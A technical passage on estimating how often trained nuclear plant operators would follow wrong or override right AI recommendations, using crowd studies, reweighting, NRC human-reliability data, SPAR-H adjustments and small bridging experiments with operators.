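An analyst can't correct a crowd study for every difference in incentives, stakes and blame, but some conclusions depend on fewer similarities between lay people and professionals than others do. A designer may be able to use a crowd study to learn which of two displays misleads operators less, even if a risk assessor can't use it to estimate how often either display will mislead them.

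### Direction, relative size and absolute rate

Suppose a plant is deciding whether its AI should show its confidence in each recommendation. In a hypothetical crowd study, *o* is 0.50 when participants see only the recommendation and 0.40 when they also see the AI's confidence. An analyst could draw three conclusions about operators from this result, each of which requires operators to resemble the participants more closely than the one before.

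| Claim | In the example | What must hold for operators too |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Showing confidence lowers *o* | The AI is less confident when it is wrong, operators take notice, and no stronger influence pushes the other way |
| Relative size | Showing confidence lowers *o* by a fifth | As above, and the display changes operators' decisions in the same proportion |
| Absolute rate | *o* is 0.40 with confidence shown | Everything that affects *o* is the same, including skill, difficulty of the cases, frequency of AI errors, time and blame |

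Even the claim about direction can fail. If the plant's AI reports 95% confidence when it is wrong, the display could raise *o*, however closely the operators resemble the study's participants. Professionals may also react unexpectedly. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, gave ten dental specialists two versions of an AI tool for diagnosing mouth lesions. One version revealed its information in stages, which the designers hoped would make people think harder and rely on the AI less. The average weight of advice was higher with that version, at 0.14 compared with 0.10. With ten people this difference could easily be chance, and a higher weight of advice does no harm if the advice is right.

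The claim about relative size depends on how the analyst expresses it. In the example, the same fall in *o* is 10 percentage points, a fifth of the rate, or a third of the odds. Suppose operators have an *o* of 0.20 without the confidence display. Their predicted *o* with the display is 0.10 if the analyst subtracts 10 points, 0.16 if the rate falls by a fifth, and about 0.14 if the odds fall by a third. At most one of these can be right, and the crowd study doesn't show which.

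Results often fail to carry over even to similar people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on how AI affects human performance, cites research on replication in the social and behavioural sciences. In that research, only about half of published claims showed the same pattern with new data, and the effects in replications were typically less than half the original size. An analyst should therefore check that the direction of an effect has been replicated among lay people before applying it to operators, and should assume that a single study's estimate of the effect's size is probably too large.

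### Reweighting by type of person

Statisticians have a standard method for carrying a result from one population to another when the two contain different proportions of the same types of people. They estimate the effect within each type, then average those effects using the proportions in the target population:

effect in target = Σ (effect within type *z*) × (share of target population of type *z*)

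Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out the theory behind this in a 2014 paper on what they call transportability. They write the formula as:

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) · P\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, such as accepting wrong advice, and do(*x*) means that researchers set the condition themselves, for example by switching on the confidence display. The asterisk marks the target population. The effects within each type come from the experiment, and only the proportions of each type come from the target population.

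Numeracy, or skill with numbers, might plausibly affect how people use a confidence figure. The invented crowd study could then break down as follows.

| Numeracy | *o* without confidence | *o* with confidence | Reduction | Share of crowd | Share of operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.44 | 6 points | 75% | 10% |
| High | 0.50 | 0.28 | 22 points | 25% | 90% |

In the crowd, the average reduction is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 22 = 10 points. With the operators' proportions, it is 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 22 = 20.4 points, so the display should help operators about twice as much. The reweighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the quarter of participants with high numeracy. If the study had 200 participants, the reweighted estimate would be about as precise as one from 60 people who matched the operators' proportions.

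The formula works only if highly numerate operators respond to the display as highly numerate crowd workers do. Pearl and Bareinboim check whether a set of types is enough to account for the differences between the populations by drawing a causal diagram of the experiment and marking each variable that differs. They also show that reweighting by the wrong variable can introduce an error. For example, operators might score higher on a numeracy test only because their training used similar questions. If the score itself didn't affect how people use the display, reweighting by it would predict a difference that doesn't exist.

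In a 2023 paper, Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman distinguish four ways in which an experiment can differ from its target: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. Operators differ from crowd workers, but so do the conditions they work under. The plant's display may look different from the study's, an error is a wrong decision at the plant rather than a wrong guess about income, and operators work on shifts with colleagues present. Reweighting by numeracy does not correct for these differences in treatment, outcome and context.

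Egami and Hartman treat predicting an effect's direction as a separate and easier aim than predicting its size. Researchers can test direction by deliberately varying the people, tasks and settings and checking whether the effect keeps the same sign. An analyst could look for crowd studies of the confidence display that cover easy and hard tasks, skilled and unskilled participants, and rare and frequent AI errors. If the display lowered *o* in all of them, it would probably lower *o* for operators too, unless their situation is far outside the range of the studies.

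### When nobody in the sample holds a licence

Reweighting cannot correct for licensing, the difference that matters most. It requires an estimate of the effect among licensed operators, and the crowd sample has no licensed operators. Each group's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, so the weight for licensed operators would be 100% divided by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, and recruiting more crowd workers would not fix it.

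Reweighting a crowdsourced sample by numeracy, age and education gives an error rate for numerate, middle-aged, well-educated lay people. Using it as an estimate for operators assumes that the licence, and the training and experience behind it, make no further difference. This assumption is easy to miss because the reweighting still produces a number.

Without any such assumption, the operators' *o* could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Assumptions narrow the range, and the analyst can state them openly:

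- If operators are no easier to mislead than crowd workers, their *o* with the confidence display is at most 0.40. This could be false where the operators' AI rarely errs, or where managers blame people for overriding it.
- If, in addition, the crowd's *o* is at most three times the operators', the operators' *o* is between about 0.13 and 0.40.

The analyst can also start from the decision and work backwards. If the plant could tolerate an *o* of up to 0.25, the crowd's rate would have to be at least 1.6 times the operators' for the operators to meet that limit. Expertise ratios from reactor simulators range from below 1 to well above that, depending on the task, but in the chest X-ray experiment the less specialised doctors' *o* was only 1.25 times the radiologists'. On that evidence, the analyst shouldn't tell the plant that operators will meet its limit.

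Replacing the range with a probability distribution adds no information about the ratio. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, demonstrate this with 21 invented data records and a simplified version of a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They first assumed that each multiplier for poor conditions was equally likely to have any value from 1 to 5, then updated that assumption with the data. For conditions with no records, the distribution did not change. Likewise, a distribution for the expertise ratio of an untested group would remain whatever was initially assumed.

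### How the NRC uses data from other fields

Reliability analysts already use data from people who are not operators to estimate operators' errors. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC's method for assessing events at nuclear plants. Its numbers draw on the IDHEAS-DATA database, which the same three staff members explain in a draft report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, covering data collected up to 2019. The sources include nuclear simulators, air traffic control records, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. In one entry, 169 people, mostly male college students, took an average of 35 seconds to compare and confirm Bluetooth numbers without distraction and 88 seconds with a red visual distraction.

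For each result, NRC staff first decide which function failed: detecting information, understanding it, making a decision, carrying out an action, or coordinating between teams. They then identify which of 20 performance shaping factors were present, such as task complexity, poor training or interruptions. For example, a study of pilots reading back messages from air traffic controllers found an error rate of 3.6% when a message had 5 key items and 23% when it had 15. The staff recorded these errors as failures of understanding that depend on task complexity, so an analyst could use the rates for a reactor crew that receives a complicated message.

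The two kinds of table in the database match two of the claims above. For three factors (task complexity, familiarity with the scenario, and the availability and reliability of information), it records absolute error rates. For the other 17, it records how much a factor changes the error rate:

weight = error rate with the factor present / error rate without it

In one experiment, people following a computerised procedure lost their place on 2% of occasions without an interruption and 14% after a 22-second interruption, which gives a weight of 7. The analyst multiplies a base rate from another source by this weight. A crowd experiment could supply a weight in the same way. The invented confidence study would give a weight of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 for leaving out the confidence display, and the analyst would not need to carry over its absolute rates.

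A factor's weight can also vary with the complexity of the task or system. In a driving study reported in the draft, inexperienced drivers made 1.75 times as many errors as experienced ones in simple conditions (21% against 12%), but only 1.28 times as many in complex ones (32% against 25%). On the reactor simulators, however, the gap between students and operators was larger on the more complex system. When several factors are present, the method adds their effects, so weights of 3 and 4 give a combined weight of 6, whereas multiplying them would give 12. Xing and colleagues found that addition fitted a limited set of studies better than multiplication, but they acknowledge that no single rule fits the wider literature.

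The staff record uncertainty mainly in words. Each entry has a column for other factors that may have affected the result and for doubts about how they classified it. For the lowest error rates that people can achieve, they also record "yes", "no", "mixed" or "unknown" for whether people had enough time, checked their own work, had a colleague check it and could correct mistakes. In German maintenance records, for instance, workers selected the wrong control on a panel 7 times in 8,058. The entry has "yes" for time and self-checking but "unknown" for colleagues' checking and correction.

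Staff give more weight to entries that more cleanly isolate one failure and one factor, and they start with the cleanest. They then try to split results that mix several failures, dividing the error rate equally between two functions if the source gives no better guide. If they can't separate the influences, they use the result only as a limit on other estimates. A crowd study's *o* would probably serve only as a limit, since lack of training, low stakes and frequent AI errors all affect it.

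The database also contains a result that resembles wrong AI advice more closely than most. Ten crews faced a simulated loss of feedwater in which the water level in the steam generators determined when to start emergency cooling. Two of the three level indicators were stuck above the 12% limit, although the generators were running dry. Seven crews failed to start the cooling in time, an error rate of 0.70 with a rough 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.93. A faulty indicator is not an AI recommendation, and the crews were also dealing with a weak pump, but the result is a reason not to assume that training protects people from misleading information. Most of the 14 teams of analysts who studied the scenario didn't identify the misleading information as a main cause, and they predicted far fewer failures.

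The draft warns that nobody had independently verified the data and recommends that practitioners check entries before using them. The NRC released a final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025, and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* in July 2025. Verification can catch a misread table, but it can't show that a student's reaction to an interruption predicts an operator's. Radziszewski and Sakurahara found that the 95th percentile of an error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th in their three examples. The ratio could be 5 to 10 when a condition had fewer than three records. These ranges account only for the shortage of data, so including doubts about relevance would widen them.

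### Arguments for and against using crowd results

One argument for carrying over crowd results is that professionals have the same attention, memory and reluctance to do tedious checks as everyone else. Xing and colleagues report consistent results between controlled cognitive experiments and complex nuclear simulations. On the Rancor simulator, errors also increased with task complexity in almost the same way for students and operators. This is a good reason to expect the same direction of effect in professionals, but a weaker reason to expect the same size, because training may already have removed most of an effect, as may have happened with the effect of accountability in the pilot experiment.

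Large samples are another advantage. Designers can test many versions of a display on lay people and save the few available professionals for the best ones. *Translating Human Subjects Research Across Domains* describes a project at Missouri S&T, a US university, that does this for AI explanations in kidney transplantation. Online participants first use the AI in a house-buying task, which the researchers chose because many people know something about buying a house and because housing data, like donor data, come in tables. They rejected sports betting because its outcomes are too random. Designs that work well then go to a field trial in the transplant setting.

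This seems a sensible use of crowd workers, but the results can't be used to estimate an error rate. The researchers deliberately chose a task on which experts could reasonably disagree, so a decision that goes against the AI may not be an error. More generally, a larger sample makes the estimate for lay people more precise but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how operators differ from them.

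An analyst with no operator data still has to use something, which justifies including a crowd study's result with a wide range. Ignoring the study could mean replacing weak evidence with a guess, and the feedwater scenario shows that expert predictions can be badly wrong. But the lack of alternatives doesn't make the study more relevant, and it also strengthens the case for testing a few professionals.

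Critics reply that an experiment can leave out most of what determines how professionals decide. Lurie and Mulligan raised this objection about judges, and dental specialists raised it with Turchi and colleagues. One specialist said, "We don't actually work this way", explaining that a diagnosis also depends on things like smoking, braces and age. Participants expected to consult an AI mainly on difficult cases, but the experiment gave them one case after another. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that uninterrupted sequences of cases may themselves encourage overreliance. If so, the *o* from a typical crowd study would be too high even for lay people at work.

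Professionals made those complaints about a study of professionals, so replacing crowd workers with specialists would not have resolved them. They are a reason to doubt any absolute rate measured on a short sequence of isolated cases. They matter less for a comparison between two displays in the same artificial format, unless the format changes how people respond to one of the displays. For example, the confidence display might help a dentist less if the dentist consults the AI only on difficult cases and the AI's confidence is nearly always low on those.

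### Stating what a result covers

Researchers could make these decisions easier by saying where they expect their results to hold. Several of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* deal with this. Researchers should define the population they want to learn about, separately from the sample they recruited, and describe both in terms of expertise in the task and familiarity with AI. They should say when readers should not extrapolate the findings and what further evidence would be needed. They should also plan in advance to compare people with different levels of skill, which requires a larger study because testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself.

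The guidelines also offer a template for reporting a result. Filled in for the confidence study, with an invented margin of error, it would read roughly: in one 30-minute session with US crowd workers judging census records, showing the AI's confidence lowered *o* by 10 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 16) compared with showing the recommendation alone. Applying this to trained staff, another task or a different AI requires more evidence.

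Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and the guidelines recommend that experts review them before anyone uses them for policy. The template covers only the change that the AI or its display caused, but a safety analyst also needs the two rates that the change is calculated from, which are 0.50 and 0.40 in this case.

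## Working an estimate and checking it with professionals

An invented example, with one crowd study and one plant, can show how much an estimate of operator error depends on the analyst's choices. The crowd study's AI was right 75% of the time (*a* = 0.75). The study's participants had an *o* of 0.50 and a *u* of 0.10, so they made errors in 20% of cases. The plant's AI is right 98% of the time.

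### Four versions of the estimate

If the analyst changes only *a*, the error formula gives 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.108. About nine tenths of this comes from *u*, the rate of overriding correct advice, which is the least credible figure for trained staff on a routine task. For example, certified baggage screeners overrode correct "no target" messages a third as often as students did.

To adjust for training, the analyst could use the overall ratios of student to operator error rates on the two reactor simulators, which were 3.3 and 1.6. Dividing both *o* and *u* by 3.3 gives a total of about 0.033. A more cautious analyst would divide only *u*, because procedural errors resemble rejecting right advice more than accepting wrong advice, and would use the smaller ratio of 1.6. That gives a total of about 0.071.

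| Adjustment | *o* | *u* | Errors after wrong advice, per 1,000 cases | Errors after right advice, per 1,000 cases | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 98 | 0.108 |
| Both rates divided by 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 3 | 30 | 0.033 |
| Both odds divided by 3.3 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 5 | 32 | 0.037 |
| Only *u* divided, by 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 10 | 61 | 0.071 |

### Dividing the rate or the odds

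The third row of the table uses odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. An *o* of 0.50 has odds of 1, and dividing by 3.3 gives odds of 0.30, which is a rate of 0.30/1.30, or 0.23. Dividing the rate itself by 3.3 would give 0.15. The choice barely affects *u*, since odds and rates are almost equal when errors are rare.

The simulator data can't show whether *o* should be a ratio of rates or a ratio of odds. Students and operators made errors on around 1% of tasks, and at rates that low the two ratios are nearly equal. They differ noticeably only at rates like 0.50, far outside the range of the data.

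SPAR-H, one of the HRA methods with a multiplier for inexperience, contains a formula that works on the odds. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give it for cases in which several bad conditions would otherwise push an HEP above 1:

HEP = *N*·*M* / (*N*·(*M* − 1) + 1)

Here *N* is the method's starting HEP and *M* is the product of its multipliers. Setting *N* to 0.50 and *M* to 1/3.3 gives 0.23 again. But the formula is meant to limit rates that bad conditions have raised, so using it to lower a rate goes beyond its intended purpose. SPAR-H's own multiplier for inexperience would not fit the example well either, because its "low" level means less than about six months of relevant experience or training, and a crowd worker has had only a few minutes.

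Combining several adjustments raises a similar problem. Suppose the analyst also expects *o* to be 40% higher in the plant because the AI errs so rarely. Multiplying the adjustments gives 0.50 × 1.4 / 3.3 = 0.21. Under the NRC's rule of adding effects, the combined weight is 1 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, and *o* is 0.35. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reviews the main methods and draws on interviews with eight people who developed or studied them. Most methods multiply, but the interviewees generally attributed this to historical convention, and the few papers that test the question tend to favour adding. Until someone runs the experiments that the paper recommends, an analyst should calculate the result both ways.

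### The figure a fault tree needs

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose the plant's tree has one event for a wrong recommendation from the AI, with a probability of 0.02, and another for the operator following it. The operator can follow a wrong recommendation only if the AI has given one, so the second event's probability has to be *o*. If *o* is 0.50, the combination has a probability of 0.01 per case. Using the total error rate of 0.108 instead would count the AI's failure rate twice and give 0.002, about a fifth of the right figure. Errors after right advice belong on a separate branch because their consequences may be quite different.

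The operator's unaided error rate can't be used in place of *o*, because people and AI tend to get the same cases wrong. Chen and colleagues give the necessary counts for their eight radiologists in an appendix. In the first round's 600 decisions, the AI was wrong 31% of the time and the radiologists' first diagnosis was wrong 37% of the time. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 11% of decisions, but both were wrong in 19%.

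The same counts give the radiologists' *o* and *u*, which can't be calculated from their total accuracy. After wrong advice, they made the wrong diagnosis in 120 of 184 decisions, an *o* of 0.65. In 112 of those 120, they had already been wrong before the advice, so the AI misled them in only eight. After right advice, they were wrong in 83 of 416 decisions, a *u* of 0.20.

The analyst should also avoid adjusting for wrong advice twice. SPAR-H has a level for misleading instruments, which raises the HEP. Applying it to a misleading AI would count the wrong advice again, because *o* already comes only from cases with wrong advice.

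The analyst also can't simply square *o* to account for a second operator. When each operator accepts 15% of wrong advice, both accept it about 2% of the time if they err independently, and 15% of the time if they always err together. Both operators see the same recommendation, and a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, so the range should include 15%.

### Why 0.50 is not an upper bound

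Even with their training, the operators' *o* could be above the crowd's 0.50. The plant's AI rarely errs, which gives them more reason to accept its advice.

Radiologists have had an *o* above 0.50 even when wrong advice was common. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced group had an *o* of about 0.80, the middle group 0.75 and the most experienced group 0.55. The least experienced group's *o* was therefore about 1.5 times that of the most experienced group, a ratio much lower than 3.3.

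*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports similar difficulties among doctors checking patients' images for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, the doctors disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis. If that 16% is a share of all decisions, the paper's other counts imply a *u* of about 0.19 and an *o* of about 0.64.

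These experiments show that neither rate is necessarily low among professionals. They don't show that professionals are easier to mislead than crowd workers, because the tasks involve difficult images and none of the experiments had a lay group. If the plant's diagnoses are as hard as these, defensible ranges are 0.15 to 0.80 for *o* and 0.03 to 0.20 for *u*. In 1,000 cases, operators would then follow 3 to 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and make about 30 to 200 errors after right ones. These ranges are wide enough to justify testing some operators.

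### A bridging study with 20 operators

A bridging study is a small experiment that tests whether a result from lay participants also holds for professionals. For example, 20 operators might each judge three cases with wrong advice, mixed with others where the advice is right. If they get nine of the 60 wrong-advice decisions wrong, the observed *o* is 0.15.

The 95% margin of error depends on how alike each operator's decisions are. The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures this. It is 0 if knowing one of an operator's decisions says nothing about the others, and 1 if each operator gets either all three cases right or all three wrong. For *n* decisions in total and *m* per operator, the margin around an observed rate *p* is:

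1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*) )

The margin of error is 0.09 if decisions are independent and 0.11 if they have a correlation of 0.2. With the wider margin, an observed 0.15 would put *o* between roughly 0.04 and 0.26. That range excludes the crowd's 0.50 but includes both predictions, 0.15 from dividing the rate and 0.23 from dividing the odds. A margin of 0.04 would distinguish the two predictions, but it would require about 430 decisions, or 143 operators with three wrong-advice cases each.

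| Operators | Wrong-advice cases each | Margin if decisions are independent | Margin with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Recruiting more operators therefore helps more than giving each one more cases. With 20 operators and a correlation of 0.2, the margin never falls below 0.07, however many cases they judge.

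A correlation of 0.2 is plausible. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked Prolific participants whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice that was right 92.5% of the time. In their statistical models, differences between participants accounted for 11% to 17% of the variation in whether answers were right, and differences between pairs of photographs accounted for 26% to 32%. These shares come from all the answers, on a log-odds scale, so they are only a rough guide to errors after wrong advice.

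The larger share for photographs affects the choice of cases. If all 20 operators see the same three wrong recommendations, the result depends heavily on whether those three happen to be easy, as it did with the eight profiles in Li and colleagues' crowd study. If different people's decisions on the same case have a correlation of 0.2, using the same three would increase the margin from 0.11 to about 0.21. Using a pool of 30 wrong recommendations, each shown to two operators, would keep the margin at about 0.11.

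If lay people can attempt the task, a few hundred crowd workers should judge the same cases as the operators, so that the analyst can compare the groups directly instead of borrowing a ratio from a reactor simulator. The ratio will still be imprecise. If the crowd's *o* is 0.50 and the operators' is between 0.04 and 0.26, the ratio could be from about 2 to 12. Including some cases without advice would also show how many of the errors operators make anyway.

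### Numbers that other researchers have reached

Twenty operators is a realistic target. In *An Empirical Study on the Use of the Rancor Microworld Simulator*, Park, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) planned to test more than 20 licensed operators and more than 20 students for about an hour and a half each, and 20 of each later took part. The researchers needed only a laptop, a desk, a chair and a power socket, whereas a full-scope simulator costs far more and requires a utility's cooperation. One planned scenario combined a ruptured steam generator tube with a failed level indicator. A bridging study could adapt it by having an AI recommend the wrong procedure.

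Medical researchers have run an experiment almost the size of the modest design. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, and the others did so in 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the doctors' *o* was about 0.38. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with the same format and 72 doctors.

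Other researchers have used fewer professionals and more cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without AI, but 7 times out of 30 when the AI gave false alarms. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. Each group presumably had three readers, so one unusually careful expert could account for much of the difference.

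| Task | Professionals who saw wrong advice | Cases each | Wrong-advice cases each | Decisions on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate scans (first round) | 8 | 75 | 23 | 184 |
| Brain scans | 9 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Written cases with ChatGPT | 22 | 6 | 3 | 66 |
| Mammograms | 27 | 50 | 12 | 324 |
| Chest X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | 265 | 8 | 2 | 530 |

The last column can mislead because decisions by the same person can be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 184 decisions on prostate scans carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the 66 decisions on written cases carry about as much as 47.

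Short sessions also make recruitment easier. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* limited each doctor to eight cases so that enough would take part. Even so, the researchers fell short of their target of 128 doctors in each group, recruiting 117 non-radiologists and 106 radiologists.

Sometimes an analyst does not need to recruit anyone because a public dataset already exists, like the one Martin used. If the dataset records each recommendation alongside the professional's final decision, the analyst can count *o* and *u* directly.

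### Keeping wrong advice rare

None of the medical experiments in the table came close to the plant's 2% rate of wrong advice. At that rate, each operator would have to judge 150 cases to see three with wrong advice. This would take two and a half hours at a minute per case, which is possible for X-ray images, but 37.5 hours at the 15 minutes per scenario that Park and colleagues allowed.

As a compromise, the analyst can show each operator 30 cases, three of them with wrong advice. Operators will then see errors five times as often as at work and may grow suspicious, so the measured *o* is likely to be too low. Putting the wrong recommendations after a long run of right ones delays the suspicion. The analyst can also report each operator's first wrong-advice case separately, because earlier errors affect it least, but this leaves only 20 decisions and a margin of error of 0.16.

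If 60 operators each worked through 50 cases, one of which had a wrong recommendation, the rate of wrong recommendations would stay at 2% and the margin would be 0.09. That is still 3,000 cases in total, and few plants could release 60 operators. A plant that already runs regular simulator training could spread the cases over several months of sessions, much as airports spread their test images over ordinary shifts.

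Telling operators that the AI is right 98% of the time while making it wrong in 10% of cases would not solve the problem, because it would repeat the mismatch in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, and operators might notice.

Crowd workers may be more useful here, because an experimenter can afford to run enough trials with them to study rare errors. Suppose their *o* is 0.50 when 10% of advice is wrong and 0.65 when 2% is wrong. If operators had an *o* of 0.15 in the 10% version, the analyst could estimate their *o* in the 2% version as about 0.20 by raising the rate in the same proportion as the crowd workers', or about 0.25 by raising the odds in the same proportion. Both estimates assume that rarity affects the two groups alike, but they start from a figure measured in operators.

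The experiment can also test whether its artificial mix of cases changes how professionals decide. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read mammograms with and without AI, using a set in which half the women had cancer. The mammograms came from routine screening, so the new readings could be compared with the original radiologists' assessments. A plant could similarly include past events and compare the operators' answers with what the crew did at the time.

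The type of wrong advice matters as much as its frequency. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the 2025 ChatGPT trial, calls for subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify, presented in random order so that nobody can detect a pattern. Real AI errors may be harder to spot, since the radiologists in Chen and colleagues' study were wrong on their own in 61% of the decisions where the AI was wrong. A bridging study should use errors that the plant's AI has made or is likely to make. Otherwise, it may measure how well operators catch errors that they won't encounter at work.

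### What to record

Whoever reviews the estimate needs to be able to rebuild it. The analyst should record:

- the counts behind *o* and *u* in the crowd study, and which participants the researchers excluded
- how often the AI was wrong in the study and is wrong in the plant, with false alarms and missed problems listed separately
- what people knew about the AI's accuracy, and whether they learned the right answers
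- each adjustment, where its value came from, whether it applies to the rate or the odds, and how it combines with the others
- the low and high ends of each estimate, and the assumption behind each end
- the bridging study's result, or the reason for not running one

The denominator of an error rate should be clear, because including people who never consulted the AI can change the estimate. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in the 2025 trial consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were wrong in 10% of the altered cases, *o* was about 0.50 among those who consulted it, compared with 0.38 among all the doctors. The 0.38 figure suits a plant where operators may ignore the AI, while 0.50 suits one where the recommendation is always on the screen.

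Kokje and colleagues' experiment shows another way to misestimate *o*. In one condition, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all cases, and since the AI was wrong in 7.5%, *o* appears to be 0.12. But in another 1.92% of cases, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared. Including these cases gives 0.38, higher than the 0.28 among participants who always saw the advice.

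Comparing counts instead of shares can reverse a conclusion. Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists caught the AI's false alarms better than its missed cancers. In the second round, the radiologists did catch more false alarms than missed cancers, but they also had more opportunities to do so. They caught false alarms in 46 of 160 opportunities (29%) and missed cancers in 15 of 32 (47%). The missed cancers came from just four scans, which is too few to establish that radiologists catch missed cancers better.

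The analyst can calculate the final range with the beta distribution, which spreads probability over rates between 0 and 1. SPAR-H's treatment of uncertainty is based on this distribution, according to EverySpec, an online library of technical standards. For 9 errors in 60 independent decisions, a standard version gives a range of about 0.08 to 0.26 for *o*.

A reviewer can often spot a bad transfer without redoing the calculation. The right-hand column uses the illustrative crowd study and plant.

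| Warning sign | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| A single number with no range | The four versions of the estimate run from 0.033 to 0.108, before any allowance for a higher *o* |
| No separate *o* and *u* | The crowd's total error of 20% fits any *o* from 0 to 0.80, and predicts a total in the plant of anywhere from 2% to 26% |
| One ratio applied to every task | Overall ratios conceal task ratios that ran from 0.6 to about 19 on the reactor simulators |
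| No figure for how often the AI is wrong | With an *o* of 0.50, operators follow 10 wrong recommendations per 1,000 cases if the AI errs 2% of the time, and 50 if it errs 10% of the time |
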